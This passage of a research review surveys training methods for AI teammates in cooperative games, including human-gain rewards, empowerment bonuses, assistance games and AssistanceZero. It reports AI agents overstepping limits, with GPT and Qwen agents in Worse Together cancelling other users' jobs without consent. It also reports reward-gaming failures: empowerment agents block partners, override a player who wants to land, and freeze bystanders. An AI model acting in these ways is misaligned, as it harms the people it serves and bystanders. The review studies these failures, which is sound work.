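| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

Both groups did better on all four human goals with the gain-trained agent than with the original. The less skilled players with the gain-trained agent even did better on all four than the top players with the original agent. The agent's training rewarded quantities close to these goals, so the improvements mainly show that what it learned with one human model carried over to real people.

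People's opinions are more independent evidence. They rated their teammates from 1 to 5 after each match.

| Rating | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, gain-trained agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, gain-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Help with the person's goals | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
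| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

On the question about help, 3 meant that the agent made no difference and 2 meant that it slightly reduced the person's ability to reach their goals. The less skilled players gave the original agent an average of 2.10, so they felt it held them back slightly. On the last two questions, 3 meant that the agent was about as good as human teammates, and both groups rated the gain-trained agent well above that.

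The reward figures help explain why the original agent took the contested monster and the gain-trained agent left it alone. If the monster carried a red or blue buff, the human reward when the person got it was 1, or 2 after multiplying by α. The agent's own reward for attacking it was 0.1, plus 0.005 for each unit of gold, so the monster would have had to yield about 380 gold to match that. In another match, a person went to the top lane. The original agent ignored them and nothing came of it, while the gain-trained agent went along and the person became the first in the game to defeat an opponent. Gao and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the agents behaved this way.

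### Winning against the person's other goals

Win rates fell by 5.3 percentage points for the top players and by 4 for the others. Chance could easily produce drops this small. If each group split its 300 matches evenly between the agents, each win rate comes from 150 games, and the margin of error on each difference is about 11 points. The simulated matches are better evidence that the agent gave up some wins, because far more of those matches were played.

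Some drop in the win rate is to be expected, since an agent has less time to attack the enemy base when it is helping one player. Gao and colleagues found that a higher α improved the human model's results on its goals but lowered the win rate. When α was too high, the team lost so often that the MVP score also fell. They set α to 2 because this helped the human model a great deal and lowered the win rate only slightly.

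The researchers also let the agent decide when to help. Its original value network estimates how well the match is going, and the agent switches to helping only when the estimate is above a threshold. It always helps at a threshold of 0 and never at 1. Raising the threshold brought more wins but less progress on the human's goals, so players could in principle set it to suit themselves. This version has played only with the human model, not with real people.

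The people in the experiment seem to have thought the exchange worthwhile. They knew their aim was to win as often as possible, and they received 5 dollars per match plus 2 for a win, yet they preferred the agent they won less often with. This was not a hard test of their preferences, since a drop of 5 percentage points in win rate costs a player only about 10 cents per match. They were also told that their teammates would help them with individual goals. That applied to both agents, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have made people care more about such goals.

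Compared with the original, the gain-trained agent helps players who want highlights and a high MVP score, but it probably competes slightly with those who only want to win. The reward table was the same for everyone, although players want different things. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) let people solve virtual-reality puzzles alone, with a companion that obeyed commands, with one that discussed a plan first, or with one that did everything. Competitive players preferred different options depending on whether they cared most about efficiency, control or cooperation, while sociable players wanted to feel a connection with the companion.

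### The choice of baseline and later work

A gain means less when the baseline is poor. The original agent left one participant "feeling isolated and undervalued", so it was not hard to improve on. If a person would score 9 with ordinary human teammates, 8 with the original agent and 8.5 with a new one, the new agent has a gain of 0.5 but is still worse than the human teammates. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, "uplift", which requires that every type of person does better with the algorithm than alone. A baseline that depends only on the state doesn't change the best policy, so making it stricter would mostly affect what the developer may claim about the agent rather than what the agent learns.

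An average gain can also hide harm to some people or in some situations. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error: leading people away from something they had right, and failing to help them with something they had missed. The researchers set a separate limit for each in an experiment where people counted shapes in a picture with an AI assistant's help. A game developer could similarly report how often an agent lowers its partner's return, as well as how much it raises that return on average.

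Nobody appears to have published a replication of the *Honor of Kings* experiment or tried human gain in another game. Yan and Zhang's *Constructing Hybrid-Driven Agents for MOBA through Player Modeling* cites the experiment as a step towards agents designed around people, but it proposes giving agents in the same game personas based on player profiles. Recent work on difference rewards mostly concerns teams of programs. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), for example, rewards each language model in a team according to how the result changes when that model is removed.

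The evidence that humans gain comes from 30 people, one game and one human model. All 30 people were experienced players, so we don't know how beginners, who are the most likely to need help, would fare. The baseline came from the human model, which played like a top player and kept the same policy throughout training, so it doesn't reflect how real people adjust to a teammate. They may take more risks once they expect protection, or leave the difficult work to the agent.

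## Rewarding the agent for keeping the human's options open

To train an agent on human gain, a designer has to decide what people want, and the *Honor of Kings* study used one list of goals for every player. A designer who doesn't know the person's goal can instead reward the agent for how much the person is able to do. Someone who can reach every part of a kitchen can reach whichever part they want. This reward encourages the agent to clear paths and open doors, and discourages it from taking or blocking things its partner could use.

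### Measuring options in bits

The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the person's next action or series of actions, and S′ is the state that results. H is entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the result before seeing what the person does, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the person's actions determine the result. The maximum is taken over all the ways the person might choose actions, so empowerment depends on what the person could do, not on what they usually do.

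Suppose the person must step onto one of four free squares and always lands on the one they choose. Their influence is greatest if they choose each square equally often. The four results are then equally likely, and the observer knows the result once they see the choice, so empowerment is log₂ 4 − 0 = 2 bits. If an agent blocks two of the squares, empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

If all four squares are free but the floor is so slippery that the person slides onto a random one whatever they try, knowing their choice doesn't help an observer predict where they will land. Empowerment is then 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Counting the reachable squares therefore measures empowerment correctly only when moves are predictable.

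### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this measure into a bonus for an assistant:

training reward = original reward + c × human's empowerment

The original reward covers whatever doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the size of the bonus.

In Case 2 of the two-target game, the fast agent took both targets even with a shared reward. Suppose the partner can influence only whether they catch target A, and they succeed 80 per cent of the time if they try. Their empowerment is 0 if the agent takes A and about 0.62 bits if it leaves A. (It is less than 1 bit because a failed attempt has the same result as no attempt.) The agent leaves A if 12 + 0.62c is more than 14, so c must be above about 3.2. The bonus gives beginners the least protection, because a partner who catches A only 30 per cent of the time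 has an empowerment of just 0.18 bits when the agent leaves A, and c would have to be about 40.

Du's team first tested the idea on a grid where a simulated person was surrounded by heavy blocks that only the agent could move. An agent rewarded for empowerment freed the person to reach their goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An agent that inferred the goal from the person's moves needed only 2.6 steps when one of its two candidate goals was right. The person succeeded in 55 per cent of trials when neither candidate was right, and in 50 per cent when the agent treated every square as a candidate. In the failed trials, the agent put a block on the real goal and the person then waited beside it, which gave the agent no new information.

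The human study used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with each of two learned copilots, which could override their controls but could not see the flags. Both copilots earned reward for landing in the right place, and one also earned an empowerment bonus. People landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17 per cent with the other (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggest that it steadied and slowed the craft but gave them somewhat less control over moving left and right.

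This is good evidence that adding an empowerment bonus can improve a task reward. It doesn't show that the bonus could replace the task reward, because both copilots received that reward.

### Estimating options in larger games

Exact empowerment is impractical to calculate in most games. In the time it takes to cook one *Overcooked* soup, a player can choose among 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, sequences of actions. For the lander, Du's team instead simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured the variance of the final positions. Variance is quick to calculate but can rank situations wrongly. Two possible end points ten squares apart have a variance of 25 and offer 1 bit of empowerment, while four in a row have a variance of only 1.25 but offer 2 bits.

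In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted an agent that could learn by watching, without a simulator. They rewarded it for another player's *choice*, the variety of states that player reaches under its own policy. One measure of choice is the entropy H(S′) alone. This equals the mutual information when moves have predictable results, but on the slippery floor it would be 2 bits for a person who controls nothing. The simplest measure is the entropy of the player's next action.

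Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the simplest version of this reward in a foraging game with apples that two players must pick up together. The agent received no reward for apples, yet its partner collected almost as many as it did with an agent trained on the partner's own reward. In a game of tag, three agents learned to shield a player from pursuers, who caught that player less often than when the agents shared the player's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the reward for preserving choice was easier to learn from because it changes at every step, whereas a penalty for being caught is rare. All the players were programs, and the agents' reward was computed from the other player's policy, which nobody can observe directly in a person.

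Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced these calculations with two learned predictions of a later state. One takes the human's current action into account and the other doesn't:

agent's reward = log [P(later state | state, human's action) ÷ P(later state | state)]

If the person's action raised the probability of what later happened from 0.25 to 1, the agent earns log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the action made no difference, the agent earns nothing. The average reward measures how much the person's actual behaviour influences what happens later, rather than the most influence they could have. Myers and colleagues call this average *effective empowerment*.

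On the grid with two blocks, the new method and AvE eventually did about equally well. With five, seven or ten blocks, AvE did worse than an agent that moved at random, while the new method did much better. The table shows average rewards in *Overcooked*, where the partner was a network that imitated human play.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | AvE | Random agent |
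|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen, but the random agent matched or beat both alternatives in two of the three kitchens. These results are better evidence that the earlier estimate fails in larger games than that the new agent is a good partner. In one recorded example from Coordination Ring, the agent followed its partner's lead. It waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. A score-trained agent might have finished the other soup instead.

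Myers and colleagues also proved that if the agent looks far enough ahead, greater effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for the human's average reward. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that a person can eventually reach any state. The reward is averaged over all those goals, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person with one particular goal.

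### Leaving decisions to the person

The newest of these methods tried with people is for writing code. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) observe in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence over what comes next. Their assistant, Empower, learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

To create training examples for the assistant, a language model reads existing programs and estimates the probability of each next piece of text. Each example ends before the combined probability falls below a threshold. If the next three pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the combined probabilities are 0.95, 0.86 and 0.26. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first two pieces and leave the third to the programmer.

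Eighteen people solved a programming problem with Empower and with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. Fourteen preferred Empower (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of the text they had accepted from Empower. Empower also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were about half as long. People may have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less, and the study did not include an assistant that was equally brief without Empower's training.

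### Options the person does not want

A person often has to give up options to reach a goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant should not try to stop people from giving up options in this way. In *Lunar Lander*, a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus overrode a player who wanted to land, and hovered instead.

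Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar failure in a small maze with an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. A dead end leaves few places to go, so an agent that looked only a step or so ahead stood at the entrance and kept its partner out. Agents that looked further ahead and gave enough weight to later choices stayed out of the way. AvE also blocked the corridor at some settings, but in its case longer horizons were the cause.

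Measures based on people's actual behaviour can also reward the agent for getting in the way. Suppose a person steps north 70 per cent of the time, because that is where the apple is, and steps in each of the other three directions 10 per cent of the time. The entropy of their moves is 1.36 bits. If the agent blocks the north square and the person moves to the other three equally often, the entropy rises to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. An agent rewarded for choice or effective empowerment one step ahead would therefore block the only square the person cares about. True empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 1.58, so it doesn't reward this particular mistake.

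It does reward others. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe an agent that chooses between two ways of treating a person who has three steps and four possible goals:

- The agent can block every goal and give the person a board with seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, and empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits.
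- The agent can freeze the switches and let the person reach any goal. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, and empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.7 bits.

An agent that maximises empowerment picks the useless switches. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that all three option-based methods have the same problem wherever a person can control more details than they have goals. This is true of many games. In a kitchen game, for example, a player can drop a plate on any square, but most squares make no difference to the soup.

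Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting attainable goals instead of reachable states:

power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Each C is the probability that the person would reach one possible goal if they tried, reduced for any delay. Squaring gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. If we ignore delay, letting the person reach all four goals gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while the switches add nothing because every C is 0. The agent doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but the designer must now supply a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one. The proposal is theoretical, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an agent could exploit the choice of goals on the list. They don't claim that either this measure or empowerment is a safe objective on its own.

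### Harm to other people

Even an agent that successfully protects one person's options can reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this *bystander disempowerment* and measure it as

bystander's empowerment with a reference agent − bystander's empowerment with the trained agent

Both terms are totals over a whole game, and the reference agent acts at random. A positive result means training made the agent worse for the bystander.

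The researchers generated 400 five-by-five grids containing walls, movable boxes, an agent, the user it served and a bystander. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which reappeared elsewhere when they reached it. One kind of agent learned to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another learned to infer and serve the user's goal. Neither agent's reward depended on the bystander. The table shows the percentage of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

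| What the agent can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two rewards gave significantly different results only in the last two rows, where the agent was most powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring agent treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment agent had less reason to do this because its estimates already allowed for the bystander moving at random.

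In the grids with the greatest harm, agents reduced the bystander's options. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner by a box because the user never needed to go there. This last case counts as disempowerment only because the agent is compared with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box. An idle agent would also have left the bystander trapped.

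To address this, the researchers rewarded the agent for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried this in 106 grids where the original agent had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give each person, and the agent has to know what every bystander can do.

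A plain sum also ignores how empowerment is divided: 4 bits for one person and 0 for another count the same as 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham's formula for groups avoids this. In its simplest form, it is

group power = −log₂ (2^−I₁ + 2^−I₂ + …)

where I₁ and I₂ are the individuals' power. An equal division gives −log₂ (¼ + ¼) = 1, and the unequal one gives −log₂ (1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. An agent maximising this total would gain little by giving more options to somebody who already has many.

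### One agent each or one for everyone

One possible remedy is to give every person their own agent, so that nobody is a bystander. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this arrangement with language-model agents in four simulated settings where users shared a limited resource. It compared a single coordinator that served everybody with teams in which each agent served one user. The agents followed users' requests and were not trained to protect options, so the experiment tested the arrangement, not empowerment as a reward.

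Teams whose agents could message each other did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. In a fully booked clinic, the teams found timely appointments for urgent patients and new ones for the patients they displaced in 70.5 per cent of cases, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator. Personal assistants placing a group order honoured a particular user's request about half as often as the coordinator did.

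Some agents competed directly. In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this, but its teams still fell far behind the coordinator. Many agents in large teams never acted, and teams spent much of the budget on jobs they didn't finish. In the group orders, agents often completed checkout before reading a message that contained the user's request.

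Better procedures removed some of these losses. When clinic agents were firmly instructed to book urgent patients and to act on information from other callers, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's. For group orders, the researchers reran games in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request. With a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without the rule. A game developer who gives each player a separate helper would need to test the whole group, because an agent can be considerate towards its own partner and still leave the other players worse off.

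## Learning what the human wants

An agent that protects its human partner's options can help without knowing the partner's goal, but it can't tell which options matter to the partner. A designer can instead make the partner's goal the agent's own objective and let the agent work out what that goal is as the two play together.

### One reward function that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set this up as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. After each step, both players receive the same reward:

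R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the agent's actions, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the agent starts out knowing only how likely each possible θ is and has to learn the rest from what the human does.

Fern and colleagues had already proposed a model in which an agent helps somebody with a hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this earlier model treated the person as part of the environment, while their own treats the person as a second player, who may choose some actions to inform the agent. They also stress that the agent should serve the person's wishes, not adopt them. A robot that sees somebody wanting coffee every morning should learn to make that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

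The agent gains nothing by outscoring its partner in such a game, because its own points count only as far as the person values them. In Case 2 of the two-target game, the fast agent took both targets under a shared reward. Suppose it doesn't know whether its partner wants team points or only points from their own catches:

| Agent's choice | Value if the partner wants team points | Value if the partner wants their own catches |
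|---|---|---|
| Take A and B | 14 | 0 |
| Take B, leave A | 12 | 8 |

If the two goals are equally likely, taking both is worth 7 on average and leaving A is worth 10, so the agent leaves A. It takes both only if the probability that the partner wants their own catches is below 0.2. Designers would have to set a prosocial weight in advance for every partner, whereas this agent's choice changes with what it learns about its partner.

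### Waiting for evidence

Suppose a person wants a tower that is either all red or all blue, and the two are equally likely. A correct block is worth 1 and a wrong one −2. If p is the probability that the person wants red, then

value of placing a red block = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

At p = 0.5 this is −0.5, and the same goes for a blue block. Waiting is worth 0, so the agent waits.

The person then places a red block. Suppose people who want a red tower start with red 90 per cent of the time, and people who want a blue one do so 10 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives

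p = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Placing a red block is now worth 0.7, so the agent places one, as it would whenever p was above two-thirds. The designer doesn't need to add a bonus for caution, because the agent waits only when its best guess is likely to do more harm than good.

The agent may also be able to ask the person what they want. If asking a question lowers the reward by 0.1 and the person always answers truthfully, asking and then placing the right block is worth 0.9, compared with 0.7 for watching one move. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to language-model assistants deciding when a question is worth asking.

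### Why the human may teach

A person can gain by making their goal easier to guess, even if they give something up to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A person might value a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would take that as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own work is worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 from their own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

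People can act differently when they are teaching, which is a problem for agents that infer a goal by assuming that people act as if nobody were watching. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, a robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach it than from ones that earned the most reward. It did best when it expected the human to be good but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't tell many preferences apart because they would lead to the same path.

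A robot can learn about what a human wants even when the human does nothing. In a cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient, because picking up any ingredient would be more likely than waiting to mislead the robot about the recipe.

### Helping to build one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

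Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero* (2025). A person and an agent build a house together in a simplified version of the video game *Minecraft*, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

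The training method PPO failed at this task. The shared reward depends on the human's actions as well as the agent's, so it is a noisy measure of how much the agent's own actions helped. Early in training, most of the blocks the agent placed were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It uses one neural network with four outputs: promising actions for the agent, the value of the current position, the probability of each type of block at every place in the finished house, and the human's likely next action. To choose an action, the agent

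1. picks a promising action and samples a human action from its predictions;
2. works out how the building would then look;
3. estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses, as in the tower example;
4. repeats this many times and favours the actions that led to the best results.

After each batch of games, the program compares the network's predictions with the real blueprint and the human's actions, and corrects the network. The table shows results with a program that imitates human builders, on houses not used in training.

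| Agent | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share of house built by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, shared reward | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO was rewarded only for the blocks it placed itself, and it got extra training in placing correct ones. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the agent may learn to compete with the human, as in Case 1, by stopping them from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

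AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play. But a version without memory of earlier moves contributed nothing to the house.

Laidlaw's team also compared AssistanceZero with two agents that learned by imitation. Both imitated simulated builders, and one then trained further on a human expert's play as an assistant. When paired with a better human model, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house, while the imitators built 2 to 3 per cent. The human model took 179 building actions with AssistanceZero, about 240 with either imitator and 245 alone.

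Sixteen people then built the same house several times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the expert-trained imitator, once with AssistanceZero and once with a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When somebody removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

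This is good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal and act on it usefully. But θ describes only the finished house, and a correct block earns the same reward whoever places it. Someone who wanted to build the roof themselves would get to build less of it as the agent got better at predicting the blueprint. To prevent this, the designer would have to include the person's share of the work in θ. People may also change their minds, or want things that no fixed list of goals includes. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games can't represent such goals, and proposes inferring them from conversation.

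### Rewards learned from people's judgements

A program can check every block of a building against a blueprint, but it has no similar way to check whether a game was fun or a teammate was considerate. For goals like these, designers can ask people to judge the agent's play and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their judgements. The agent then learns to maximise the predictions.

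People may give each game a rating or say which of two games they prefer. For comparisons, the usual assumption is

probability that people prefer game X to game Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

where r is the reward the model assigns. Suppose people watch an agent hand its partner an onion in one game and ignore the partner in another, and three out of four prefer the first. The model fits this best if it gives the first game about 1.1 more reward than the second, since 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.1) is about 0.75.

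Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common method for training chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues see two weaknesses in it. People can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions, and an agent rewarded for each reply on its own has little reason to ask what the person wants. They left the method out of their game experiment because they found it hard to apply to single building moves, so the experiment doesn't show how it compares with other approaches in a game.

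### A reward for the player's experience

*CollabBench* (2026) used a language model instead of people as the judge. The researchers adapted two cooperative games, *Overcooked* and one in which two players find household objects and put them in the right place. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played the partner, following profiles that described, for example, an anxious player who keeps asking for confirmation or a loner who avoids communication.

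They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on two kinds of reward. The first was for finishing the task. In the household game it was

task reward = e^(−0.025 × max(0, steps − 40))

so a game of 40 steps or fewer earned 1 and a game of 60 steps earned about 0.61. The second was for the simulated player's experience at each step. A judge that knew the player's profile gave a score of up to 1 for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy, which counted at a quarter of its value. Sending a message earned another 0.01, and an invalid action cost 0.1.

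The table shows results in the household game with the trained model as the first player. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the ratings on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Training | Steps to finish | Helpfulness | Trustworthiness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 1.22 | 2.58 | 2.50 |
| Task reward only | 58.4 | 1.00 | 2.58 | 2.45 |
| Task and experience rewards | 71.6 | 1.43 | 3.03 | 3.33 |

With the task reward alone, the agent became much faster but gradually stopped sending messages and played almost as if it were alone. Adding the experience reward kept it communicating and raised all three ratings, but the agent took about 13 more steps. The difference was larger when the agent was the second player: helpfulness fell from 1.04 to 0.38 with the task reward alone and rose to 1.45 with both rewards.

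Some of this difference comes from the scoring. Agents that send messages in fewer than 15 per cent of their turns lose up to 2 points from their ratings, even if their partners don't mind the silence.

A study with 15 people provides a more independent check. Both trained agents finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained one, and people rated the agent trained with both rewards higher on all three qualities. They described the agent trained with only the task reward as efficient but cold. However, the questionnaire asked whether the agent kept them updated, which is close to what the message bonus rewarded.

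In *Overcooked*, training raised trustworthiness and empathy less than in the household game, and helpfulness rose from 0.45 to only 0.74. Timing seems to be hard for much larger models too. In one game, DeepSeek-V3.1 played both roles in a kitchen where the agent had to pass onions and dishes to its partner across a shared counter. The agent filled the counter with onions, which helped neither player because it left no room for the dish its partner needed to serve the soup.

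### PUBG Ally, a teammate that takes spoken instructions

Players can also tell an agent what they want. PUBG Ally is an AI teammate for the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. Its developer, KRAFTON, ran a two-week public beta in June 2026. In an interview with NVIDIA, which supplies some of the technology, the developers explain that a small language model interprets the player's speech and the state of the match, then selects what Ally says and does. Conventional programmed rules handle aiming, movement and other fast reactions. Ally also stores players' preferences. One player asked it to look out for a particular rifle, and in later matches it found the rifle without being asked.

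KRAFTON has published part of the training process. The small model learned from examples of good behaviour, which a larger language model produced from a detailed description of the game. According to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, the company then rented internet cafes and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with successive versions. KRAFTON initially used its own measure of a good teammate, a weighted sum of figures about dialogue and action. The testers ranked the versions quite differently, so KRAFTON adjusted the weights to match what they valued.

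These accounts don't give the measure's formula or weights, provide a reward function, or say whether Ally learned by reinforcement learning. They also don't compare players' results with and without Ally. The player comments suggest that Ally can learn simple preferences, but there is no public evidence on whether it ever takes things its partner wanted.

### When the model of the human is wrong

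An agent can infer a goal from behaviour only if it has an accurate model of how people with that goal behave. In the tower example, the agent's model has 90 per cent of people starting with the colour they want. If only 60 per cent do, because many people pick up the nearest block, the true probability that someone who starts with a red block wants red is 0.6. Placing another red block then has an expected value of −0.2, but the agent calculates it as 0.7 and places the block.

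Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with eight different human models to test how much the choice of model matters. The table compares three types of human model with real people building alone.

| Builder | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 95% |
| PPO, trained to maximise reward | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 75% | 91% |

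The reward-maximising models built too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. Agents trained with them did worst when paired with the other models. The combined models produced the best agents. All the human data came from 18 games played by five people, so a fairly small amount of real play can be useful.

A wrong model can also leave the person unable to correct the agent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a building game in which two blocks are already stacked and two more are needed. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places the next block and the robot the last.

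Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone. Somebody who wants the wide shape must then play at the side, while somebody who wants the tall one does so half the time. If the robot starts with a belief b that the human wants the wide shape, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.3 this is only 0.46, so the robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape and puts the last block on top. If the human plays on top instead, the robot plays at the side. The robot builds the tall shape either way, as it does whenever b is below one-third.

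Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that treats the human's moves as deliberate signals. If the human wants the tall shape, it is slightly safer to place a block on top, because the robot then has no doubt about what to do. A block at the side must therefore mean the human wants the wide shape. The human can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

The solution works only if people signal this way. If they play as if they were alone, half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side and get the wide one. With b = 0.3, the signal-reading robot would then build the wrong shape in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 per cent of games, compared with 30 per cent for the first robot. Its advantage is that people who get the wrong shape can learn to play differently next time, whereas people who want the wide shape can do nothing to get it from the first robot. These results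 are calculated, so they don't show how quickly real people would learn the signal.

### Simulated players in place of people

*CollabBench* trained its agent entirely with language models that played people. Research on chat assistants suggests that this kind of training may do little to help real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and tested the copies with 283 people. The assistant trained with a role-playing language model earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, the figure was 58.1 per cent.

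Giving the role-players personalities, as *CollabBench* does, helped, but training with the learned simulator still worked better. On a set of real user requests, the assistant trained with these role-players beat the untrained one 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.4 per cent for the assistant trained with the simulator. Using a larger language model as the role-player brought no clear improvement.

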